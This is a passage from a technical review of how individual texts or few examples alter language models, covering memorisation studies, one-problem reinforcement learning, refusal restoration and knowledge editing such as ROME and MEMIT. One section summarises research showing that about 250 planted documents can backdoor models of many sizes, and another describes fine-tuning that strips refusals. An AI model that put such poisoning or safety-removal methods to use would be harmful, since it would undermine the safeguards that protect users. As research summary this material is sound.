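Speck and Shepard's batches happened to contain the same number of tokens as these small ones, 262,144. Their models trained on another 2.4 billion tokens after the swap, most of the way to the 2.8 billion at which the line reaches zero. If the same line applied to their experiment, about 2 percent of the peak gain would have been left at the end, or roughly 0.001 nats per token, which was too small for them to detect. The agreement may be partly luck, because the models differ more than fiftyfold in size, but their failure to find an effect is what one would expect from the earlier work.

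### How many exposures a fact needs

Another approach is to fill a model with facts and measure how much it holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the details were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did. They counted each appearance of a fact as one exposure, whatever the wording.

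Models of up to half a billion weights stored at most about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. One person's details take 47.6 bits to store, so at the higher rate a model as small as Speck and Shepard's could hold the details of about 5 million people, not counting the information in their names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this result with a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight, and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

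These results describe how much a model can hold when it is full, so they don't show that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn a fact. A model with spare capacity might learn a particular fact from far fewer.

But nearly everything in those biographies was worth storing, which isn't true of the internet. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of unhelpful text for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 after 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000. Junk text therefore interferes much more with storing rare facts than common ones. Marking the useful texts with a special token at the start, much as a website's name might mark a reliable source, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

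Varied wording mattered here too. Allen-Zhu and Li note that models trained on biographies with a single wording could memorise the text, but earlier work had found that they could barely use its facts for anything else.

### Verbatim memory and single copies at larger scale

Larger experiments save money by inserting many texts into the same training run. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with extra texts and one without. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Comparing inserted texts with similar ones left out gives the average effect of an exposure, but it can't isolate a single text's effect on the whole model the way twin runs can.

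The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted Wikipedia passages detectably better when its training data contained 4 copies of them. On a stricter test of word-for-word memory, differences only started to show at 16 copies, so a text can affect a model's predictions well before the model can recite it.

For some benchmark questions, a single copy raised accuracy at the end of training. This is the best evidence here that one exposure can have a lasting effect. It doesn't contradict Speck and Shepard, whose experiment could easily have missed a small remaining gain. Averaging over many questions makes small gains much easier to detect. But the gain mostly didn't carry over to other questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides which of two things a sentence refers to, seeing a question in one format even made the model less accurate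 on the same question in another format.

Wei and colleagues also found that the models' accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger model identified a missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when it contained only the person's name. At high repetition counts, training on paraphrases instead of identical copies improved its answers to name-only prompts.

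Timing mattered as well. When the smaller models saw the extra texts only in the first quarter of training, they had no measurable memory of them at the end. When the texts came in the last quarter, the models remembered more than if the same copies had been spread throughout. By that standard, Speck and Shepard inserted their passage at nearly the worst time for it to last. Models also remembered less when the same number of copies was mixed into 500 billion tokens of training text instead of 100 billion.

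In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside one training run of 210 billion tokens and found a similar pattern. Including benchmark questions with their answers 4 times raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point, while including them 144 times raised it by 19 points. The model became better at predicting a batch of text immediately after training on it, then lost much of the improvement. A standard test based on the loss couldn't detect that ordinary text had been in the training data if it had appeared only once.

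They also reused the made-up facts from Chang and colleagues. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how well the model was learning the facts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of questions about them correctly. This partly fills a gap in the earlier experiment, which measured only probabilities, but it took repeated exposure to the facts and regular adjustments by the program.

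In another of their experiments, the model completed 74.4 percent of one set of sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared word for word in its training data. Reciting a text therefore does not prove that a model was trained on that exact text.

### When a few hundred documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting documents in a training set to make a model misbehave, often by creating a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. If adding ordinary text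 diluted the effect of this kind of training data, the larger training sets should have needed more planted documents.

The conflict with dilution may be smaller than it looks. In those main experiments the models grew along with their training sets, whereas Wei and colleagues added text while keeping model size fixed. Wei and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, found that larger models learn more from each exposure, and this could offset some or all of the dilution. That is a conjecture, and the comparison across model sizes can't confirm it or rule it out.

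The task was also easier than learning a biography. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and says they trigger low-stakes behaviours, so the result may not extend to complicated facts or abilities. Because the 250 documents all teach the same behaviour, they resemble Allen-Zhu and Li's 100 exposures more than they resemble a single passage about a pianist.

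## Experiments that fine-tune on one text or one problem

Two of the fine-tuning experiments below used batches of eight, compared with 256 rows for Speck and Shepard and 2,048 for Chang and colleagues, so each example contributed a far larger share of each gradient step. The network also already has useful features that a small change can build on.

### Loss curves that fall in steps

In 2023, Howard and Whitaker saw a pattern in their training loss that they took for a bug. They were fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs, or passes through the data. The loss hardly changed during the second and third epochs, but it dropped abruptly at the start of each, from about 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to under 0.2. The model typically assigned the right answer a probability of about 45 percent before the first drop, 61 percent after it, and more than 82 percent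 after the second.

Other people who fine-tuned language models told Howard and Whitaker they had seen the same curves. Some had written their own training software, which made a bug in one popular library less likely. The model's loss fell suddenly and sharply when the second epoch began and it moved from new questions to ones it had trained on exactly once. Howard and Whitaker concluded that it could recognize questions after seeing them once.

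They tested this idea by varying the learning rate. They kept the questions in the same order for two epochs, and in each epoch the learning rate rose over the first tenth of the questions and then fell. In the second epoch, the loss was lowest on questions that the model had first met at a high learning rate, as expected if the model remembered them. The training loss rose towards the end of that epoch, among questions that the model had first met at a low learning rate. A bug that took effect at the start of each epoch wouldn't have produced this pattern, because it would have lowered the loss at once.

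Whitaker also posted his own small replication, which cost two dollars to run. It fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on 5,000 programming examples in batches of eight. The steps appeared again when the model went through the 5,000 examples three times, but not when it went through 15,000 different examples once, so they depended on repetition. Each example came up again after about 625 gradient updates, and the effect of a single exposure was still visible by then.

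This is good evidence that one exposure can improve retention for a while. But each loss curve averages over many examples, so it can't show how many of them the model remembered or how well. Howard and Whitaker didn't do twin runs or vary the batch size, although others had suggested that the effect was strongest with small batches.

The loss curves are weak evidence of how far the effects of training on one question spread to others. The loss on unseen questions rose when the model started to recognize the ones it had trained on. Howard and Whitaker attributed this to overconfidence, and in another run the model's accuracy on unseen questions kept improving while the loss got worse. A reader of Whitaker's replication asked how a model could become overconfident, since a network keeps no record of how well it did on the last few batches. Training on remembered questions probably changed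 weights that also affect confidence on new ones, but the loss curves can't confirm this.

Howard and Whitaker also guessed that rewording the training examples might no longer help much, because the model would get the same information either way. Later work on made-up facts suggests that rewording does help. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples made a fact far more usable, and Wei and colleagues found that paraphrases helped models answer questions that named only the person.

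### One strange text, many times over

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how individual texts changed a model. They used the language model Gemini to write Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "haggis". The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain true statements to words in random order. One text starts with hurricanes and ends by claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

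Each text had its own training run. The rest of the training data was ordinary, either instructions with good responses or Wikipedia articles, in batches of eight examples. The text under study replaced one example in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches, so the model trained on it 20 to 40 times rather than once.

Sun and colleagues then calculated two scores from the probability of the keyword before and after training:

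- Memorization score: P_after(keyword | the text's own opening) ÷ P_before(keyword | the text's own opening)
- Priming score: the average of P_after(keyword | test phrase) ÷ P_before(keyword | test phrase), over a set of test phrases on the same theme

For "vermilion", the test phrases included "The color of the sand typically is". If training raised the probability of "vermilion" at the end of the training text from 0.0001 to 0.5, the memorization score would be 5,000. Suppose there were only two test phrases, and the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.00001 to 0.0002 after one and to 0.0001 after the other. The ratios would be 20 and 10, and the priming score would be 15. The model would still almost never say "vermilion" after either phrase, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a visible error.

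After training on the hurricane text, a model completed a sentence about polluted water by saying that it was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion. It also used "vermilion" for sand and human skin. These failures of selectivity mostly stayed within the theme, and texts about colours had much less effect on phrases about countries or jobs. The first-order formula from earlier suggests this pattern, because two contexts that both call for a colour probably have similar hidden vectors.

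Sun and colleagues tested whether eight properties measured before training could predict the amount of priming. The best predictor was the probability the model already gave the keyword in its text. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

A single gradient step can't easily account for this. In the two-word example, the push towards the right word would be only about a tenth smaller if its probability started at 0.1 instead of 0.001. The difference grows when training repeats the text until the model has learned it, because a surprising word's probability has further to rise. Raising it to 0.9 takes an increase of 9.1 in the gap between the two words' scores if it starts at 0.001, but only 4.4 if it starts at 0.1. The larger total push could cause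 more spillover. Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation and checked it over the first five gradient steps. Priming grew along with memorization in PaLM 2, as it should if the explanation is right, but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers write that they still don't understand the mechanism.

They also spaced the exposures out, giving the model the text once every 20 batches. The link between a surprising keyword and priming was clear after only three appearances, the closest their experiments come to a single exposure. But each time, the text made up about 32 times as large a share of the batch as Speck and Shepard's passage did in its one step. The link was much weaker when the texts were in the prompt instead of the training data.

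### Two ways to limit the spread

If a low starting probability causes priming, raising it without changing the claim should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with "stepping stones", rewritten texts that lead up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas. For example, a text might link joy with warmth, warmth with bright reds, and bright reds with vermilion, which makes the last word less surprising. They rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

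Texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower when measured again, so some of the decline may be statistical. But the stepping stones worked better than either ordinary rewording or adding the text's logical consequences, which suggests that the lower surprise mattered.

Their other remedy was to change the update instead of the text, by discarding the largest 8 percent of the weight changes. This lowered the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96 percent, while the model retained most of what it had learned from the text and predicted Wikipedia as well as before. Discarding 4 percent helped only a little.

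They found this by accident, and it is hard to explain. When they did the opposite and kept only the largest 15 percent of the changes, the model retained both the memory and the priming. Either the largest changes or the smaller ones are therefore enough to store a text, but the smaller ones cause much less priming. Discarding the largest changes also worked in Gemma and Llama. This suggests that a model can retain a text without poor selectivity, at least as measured by the probability of one keyword. The scores don't show whether a model could do anything else with the new claim.

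### One mathematics problem and two million answers

The experiments described so far train a model to predict a given text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks whether each is correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a single problem.

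Their training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. The model writes eight answers, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training signal for an answer is

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If six of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and this signal is zero.

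The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has 1.5 billion weights and had already been trained extensively on mathematics. Training it on one geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one produced the same score. The model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent after training on the one problem, compared with 35.9 percent after training on the larger set.

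Another problem, about wind pressing on a sail, worked nearly as well and raised the MATH500 score to 72.8 percent. The pressure is proportional to the area of the sail and the cube of the wind speed. The solver has to find the constant, 1/256, from one case and then calculate the wind speed in another, which is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The answer key gave 12.8, but this error made little difference.

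"One example" here means one problem. In each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 copies of that problem, or 1,024 answers, and received eight gradient updates. Over the 2,000 steps behind the 73.6 percent score, it wrote about 2.05 million answers and received 16,000 gradient updates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves no computation compared with training on the full set, and may need more.

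To choose the problem, they first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each one varied during training. But most of the other problems they tried individually also produced large gains, raising the best MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The two clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key, which raised it by 18 points, and one that was too hard, which raised it by 9. The researchers reported results from the point in each run with the best average test score, which slightly overstates the performance of all the trained models.

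The model's accuracy on its one training problem approached 100 percent within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, the average score on six tests rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. An extra term in the training objective encouraged varied answers, so the model still occasionally made mistakes. A single wrong answer among eight produces a training signal of about −2.6, enough for training to continue. Late in the run, the model's answers to the training problem mixed a correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable.

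### Ability the model already had

Training on one problem about a sail improved the model's scores in all seven subjects of MATH500, even though the problem contains almost no information about number theory or probability. Wang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of elicitation, meaning the training brought out an ability the model already had. The untrained model could also do nearly all of the sail problem, and it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of 128 attempts.

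Other results in the paper support this view. Putting the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt raised the MATH500 score from 36.0 to 59.0 percent without changing the weights. Training only on the term that encourages variety, with no reward for correct answers, brought the score to 63.4 percent after 20 steps.

Much of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly. The scoring program reads the final answer from a marked box, and the untrained model produced a box for only 60 percent of the MATH500 problems. To measure the effect of format, Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer to the sail problem that the program could read, whether right or wrong. This raised the MATH500 score to 65.4 percent. Format training alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement from training on the sail problem (29.4 of 36.8 points). It gave about two-thirds of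 the improvement in the average score across the six tests.

"Format" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the untrained model often gave no correct answer anywhere in its response. It scored only 35.8 percent even when a second language model searched the whole response for one. Roughly 40 percent of its responses ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching a final answer, so part of what it learned in training was to finish its responses.

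The remaining 7.4 points on MATH500 are the part of the gain most likely to reflect better reasoning. They seem to depend on what the problem requires. When Wang and colleagues cut the sail problem down to its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the model trained on it scored 65.4 percent, the same as when it was rewarded for format alone. Rewarding the wrong answer 4, which the model sometimes guessed, gave only 57.0 percent.

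The formula for the training signal shows why elicitation differs from adding knowledge. This kind of reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model what a morvet is if none of its guesses were ever right, because every guess would get the same reward of zero. Training on the sentence itself can teach it this, because the sentence supplies words the model would not have produced.

### When the ability is missing

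If training on one problem mainly brings out existing ability, it should do little for a model that lacks that ability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic. They judged how well a model already fitted a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, eight of those attempts chosen at random have a 50 percent chance of including the correct one.

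They trained each model for 300 steps on one selected problem and compared this with training on a full set. The table gives accuracy in percent. Operation tests whether a model can apply newly defined mathematical operations, and SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | One selected problem | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
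| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem gave Qwen most of the improvement on MATH500 that training on the full set did, but gave Llama none. On SynLogic it helped neither model, although both improved a good deal with the full set. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on one example works only where the model and task already fit well. Randomly chosen problems also raised Qwen's MATH500 score, to between 58 and 63 percent, so careful selection was not essential.

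Another possible explanation for the gains is that Qwen had seen the test questions before. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 21 percent of the problems, and Llama did so for 4 percent. But neither model could complete any of the Operation questions, and both still improved on them after training on one problem, so memory of the test can't explain all the gains.

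A weakness in the evidence on logic is that the starting accuracy on the selected puzzle was zero, and a model that never solves a problem gets no signal from it. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen initially solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. Both models quickly learned to solve them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. This more convincing test shows that training on one problem can help a model solve similar problems even when it doesn't raise the model's general ability.

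It is also not entirely clear what counts as a good fit. Wu and colleagues class a set of reasoning tasks called BBH as a poor fit for Qwen and Operation as a good one, yet Qwen started at 45.2 percent on BBH and only 27.2 percent on Operation. They judge fit from repeated attempts rather than from these scores, so the two can differ, but someone who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have made the wrong prediction.

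### Restoring refusals with one example

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have reported that fine-tuning on very little harmful data can undo this training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that restoring the refusals can also take very little data. They fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then trained each on one harmless exchange in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines.

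The training went through that exchange ten times rather than once. The table shows the percentage of malicious test requests that each model failed to refuse.

| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair worked on test requests about many subjects other than computer security. In models that had also learned a useful task, such as writing database queries, it lowered performance on that task by at most 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4.1, but had to use ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least that many.

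The models ended up close to their own original levels, though somewhat safer. Mistral was the least cautious of the three at both the start and the end. This looks more like recovering an earlier behaviour than learning a new one, which would make the repair another case of elicitation.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the gradient. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. In four models, the 20 largest pieces of the gradient for a refusal accounted for 86 to 95 percent of its squared size. Changing the weights along 20 such directions was enough to restore refusals. They also report that the main directions were nearly opposite to those of the harmful training.

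Katz and colleagues proved that any short exchange would give a low-rank change, so the low rank is not very informative. Different refusals also change the weights in similar directions, which is more informative. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the average of the whole candidate set by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means complete overlap.

Some of that overlap may come from similar wording. Kim and colleagues found that gradients depend heavily on the form of the answer, and one model had written all the candidate refusals. Shared wording would also help explain why one refusal can replace many. The subject of the refusal still made some difference. One Llama 2 model complied with 95.2 percent of malicious requests. A general refusal lowered that to between 0 and 0.3 percent, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4 percent.

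Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes through the one example. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the effective rank of the curvature is small, the number of steps needn't grow with the size of the model. The number of steps depends instead on the effective rank, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. Their measurements make a small effective rank plausible but don't establish it, because they measured the slopes of the loss but not how those slopes change.

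## How knowledge editing writes one fact into the weights

In fine-tuning, the gradient determines which weights change and by how much. Knowledge editing instead starts with one fact and uses a theory of how the network retrieves it to calculate the change to the weights. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

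ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of Seattle", the subject is "The Space Needle", the relation is "is located in the city of", and the object is "Seattle". The subject and relation form a prompt, and the object is the answer. An edit keeps the prompt and changes the answer, for example from Seattle to Paris.

### A feed-forward layer as a key-value store

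Each block of a language model has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layer contains the pair of matrices that Katz and colleagues studied. The first matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's current vector into a longer one. The second matrix, W, turns the longer vector into an output, which the network adds to the token's vector.

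Meng and colleagues treat the longer vector as a key and the output as a value. At the end of the words "Space Needle", the key would identify the tower, and W would return a value that includes its location. One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, WK should be as close as possible to V. There are usually too many pairs for an exact match, so the researchers assume that pretraining has found the W with the smallest total squared error. This is a convenient simplification, because pretraining does not directly minimize that error.

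### Causal tracing

To find which layers matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the same prompt through the network three times.

1. In the clean run, they recorded all the network's internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the network could no longer tell what the prompt was about.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put one internal vector back to its clean value, and let the network continue from there.

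If restoring one vector brings back much of the right answer's probability, that vector carries information the network needs. The researchers repeated the third run for every token and layer.

They applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, could already complete. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.5 percent in the corrupted ones. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Vectors in the last layers, just before the answer, also had a strong effect, as expected, because the network computes its prediction from them.

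They then restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once, either feed-forward or attention. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. In another test, restoring an early vector had little effect when they held the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, so the early layers seem to depend on later feed-forward layers to turn a name into information about what it names.

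From this they proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve the subject's properties when the network reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies them to the position where the network predicts the answer. The pattern has exceptions. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name.

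### The calculation

ROME edits the matrix W in a single layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

1. Find the key k\*. The program puts short random texts in front of the subject, runs each through the network, and averages the keys at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues used 20 such texts.
2. Find the value v\*. The program replaces the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector, and uses gradient descent to find one that makes the new answer probable. A second term in the loss discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weights stay fixed during this step.
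3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*:

ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀC⁻¹ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor, v\* − Wk\*, is the difference between the desired output for k\* and the current one. The row vector k\*ᵀC⁻¹ determines how strongly the update affects the output for each input, and the denominator scales the update so that the output for k\* becomes exactly v\*. The update has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

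C is KKᵀ, the sum of every stored key's outer product with itself. It is large in directions where keys often have large components. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stored in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that they recorded while running the model on Wikipedia text. This gives C up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula.

The formula follows from requiring the new matrix Ŵ to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly while keeping the total squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. The matrix W that minimizes this error without the requirement satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement with Lagrange multipliers gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves ΔW·C = Λk\*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λk\*ᵀC⁻¹. Since Ŵk\* = v\*, ΔW·k\* must equal v\* − Wk\*, which determines Λ.

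### An example in two dimensions

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and the edit must make W map k\* = (1, 1) to v\* = (3, 1). The gap between the current output, (1, 1), and v\* is (2, 0).

If C is also the identity, the row vector is (1, 1) and the denominator is 2. The change to W is [[1, 1], [0, 0]], written row by row. The edited matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required. But it also turns the unrelated key (1, 0) into (2, 0), which shifts that output by 1. The output for (0, 1) shifts by 1 too.

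Suppose the stored keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), which makes C the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Then k\*ᵀC⁻¹ is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and the change is [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]]. The edit is still exact, because 0.4 + 1.6 = 2. The output for the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.4, while the output for the rare key (0, 1) shifts by 1.6.

Using C therefore moves the damage from common inputs to rare ones. The squared shifts over the five stored keys sum to 5 with the first change and to 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2 with the second. A plain gradient step on one token lacks this protection because it uses the key itself in place of k\*ᵀC⁻¹, which is equivalent to setting C to the identity.

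### ROME's original scores

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They tested each edit on the original prompt, on two paraphrases, and on ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true and should remain. An edit passed the first two tests if the new answer became more probable than the old one, and the third if the old answer stayed more probable.

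The table gives the results in percent for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL. The limited version of fine-tuning caps how far each weight can move. MEND is a learned editor, a second network that produces the weight changes.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
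| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All four methods changed the answer to the prompt, but only ROME also changed it for nearly all paraphrases without changing many answers about similar subjects. In a test of 2,000 facts on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, ROME scored 99.9 percent for changing the answer to the prompt, 99.1 percent for changing it on paraphrases, and 78.9 percent for preserving answers about similar subjects.

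Checking that the new answer is more probable than the old one is a fairly weak test, since both could be improbable. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points above the old one's on the edited prompt, but only 62.7 points above it on paraphrases. These scores cover retention, selectivity and the easier half of reach. Edits do much worse on questions about a new fact's consequences.

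On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8 percent of 10,000 edited prompts. Its accuracy on unrelated facts didn't change, but Meng and colleagues warn that those facts are chosen at random, so the test would miss most damage. After the edit about Curie, for instance, the MEND-edited model also generated text saying that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in medicine. The ROME-edited model still generated text calling him an astronomer, as the unedited model had.

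Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from edited models for 50 facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from limited fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### Writing a fact where the model may not have stored it

Later work found that ROME's edits work at widely separated layers, which weakens the inference from ROME's success that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME on 100 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Edits in layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 succeeded on the original prompt in 100, 100, 97 and 94 percent of cases. The paper traces this finding back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which had compared causal tracing with the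 layers where edits work.

Depth mattered much more for paraphrases, where success fell from 99.5 percent at layer 5 to 73.0 percent at layer 20. He and colleagues suspect that in later layers the subject's key depends more on the wording around it, so a paraphrase produces a key that the edit doesn't match. Causal tracing may therefore still help in choosing a layer to edit, but a successful edit there is weak evidence that the model had stored the old fact in that layer. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues similarly warn in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) that the layer these methods edit is not necessarily where a fact is stored.

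### Thousands of facts at once with MEMIT

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The main mathematical change, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, is that MEMIT drops the requirement that each key give exactly the new value. It minimises the squared errors on new and old pairs together, which gives

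ΔW = R K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the gaps between wanted and current outputs. Here the size of C does matter, because it sets how heavily the old pairs count against the new ones. In the two-dimensional example with C as the identity, this formula turns (1, 1) into (2.33, 1) instead of (3, 1). In return, the bystander's output shifts by 0.67 instead of 1.

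MEMIT also divides the needed change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first layer gets a sixth of the change, the next gets a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last gets the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because each edit changes the inputs to the layers above.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent on edited prompts, 88.6 percent on paraphrases and 73.7 percent on similar subjects. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 percent on all three. But with only a few edits, ROME handled paraphrases better than MEMIT, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make all 10,000 edits, or about 2.7 seconds per fact.

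### Learned editors and MEND

MEND uses an auxiliary network, trained on example edits, to turn the ordinary gradient for a new fact into a different update. The method doesn't rely on a theory of where facts are stored. The network can work on the few vectors that make up the gradient, rather than on whole matrices, because the gradient of a short text has low rank. According to the original ROME experiments by Meng and colleagues, a MEND edit takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but only after the auxiliary network has been trained for hours or days.

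The results depend on what that training rewards. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact itself, its score on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL rose from 65.4 to 97.0 percent. But its score on similar subjects fell from 37.9 to 5.5 percent, because the edited models preferred the new answer for almost all of those subjects too.

### AlphaEdit and unused directions

ROME and MEMIT penalize changes to the outputs for common inputs. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent any such change for a sample of facts to be preserved. It takes the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds their null space, which here means the directions perpendicular to all of those keys. It then multiplies the update by a projection matrix P that keeps only the part of the update in those directions, so the output for each sampled key stays exactly the same.

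In the two-dimensional example, suppose all the sampled keys are multiples of (1, 0). The direction (0, 1) is then unused, so the update can depend only on an input's second entry. Ignoring a term that keeps the update small, AlphaEdit would change W by [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. This would leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged but shift the output for (0, 1), which wasn't in the sample, by 2.

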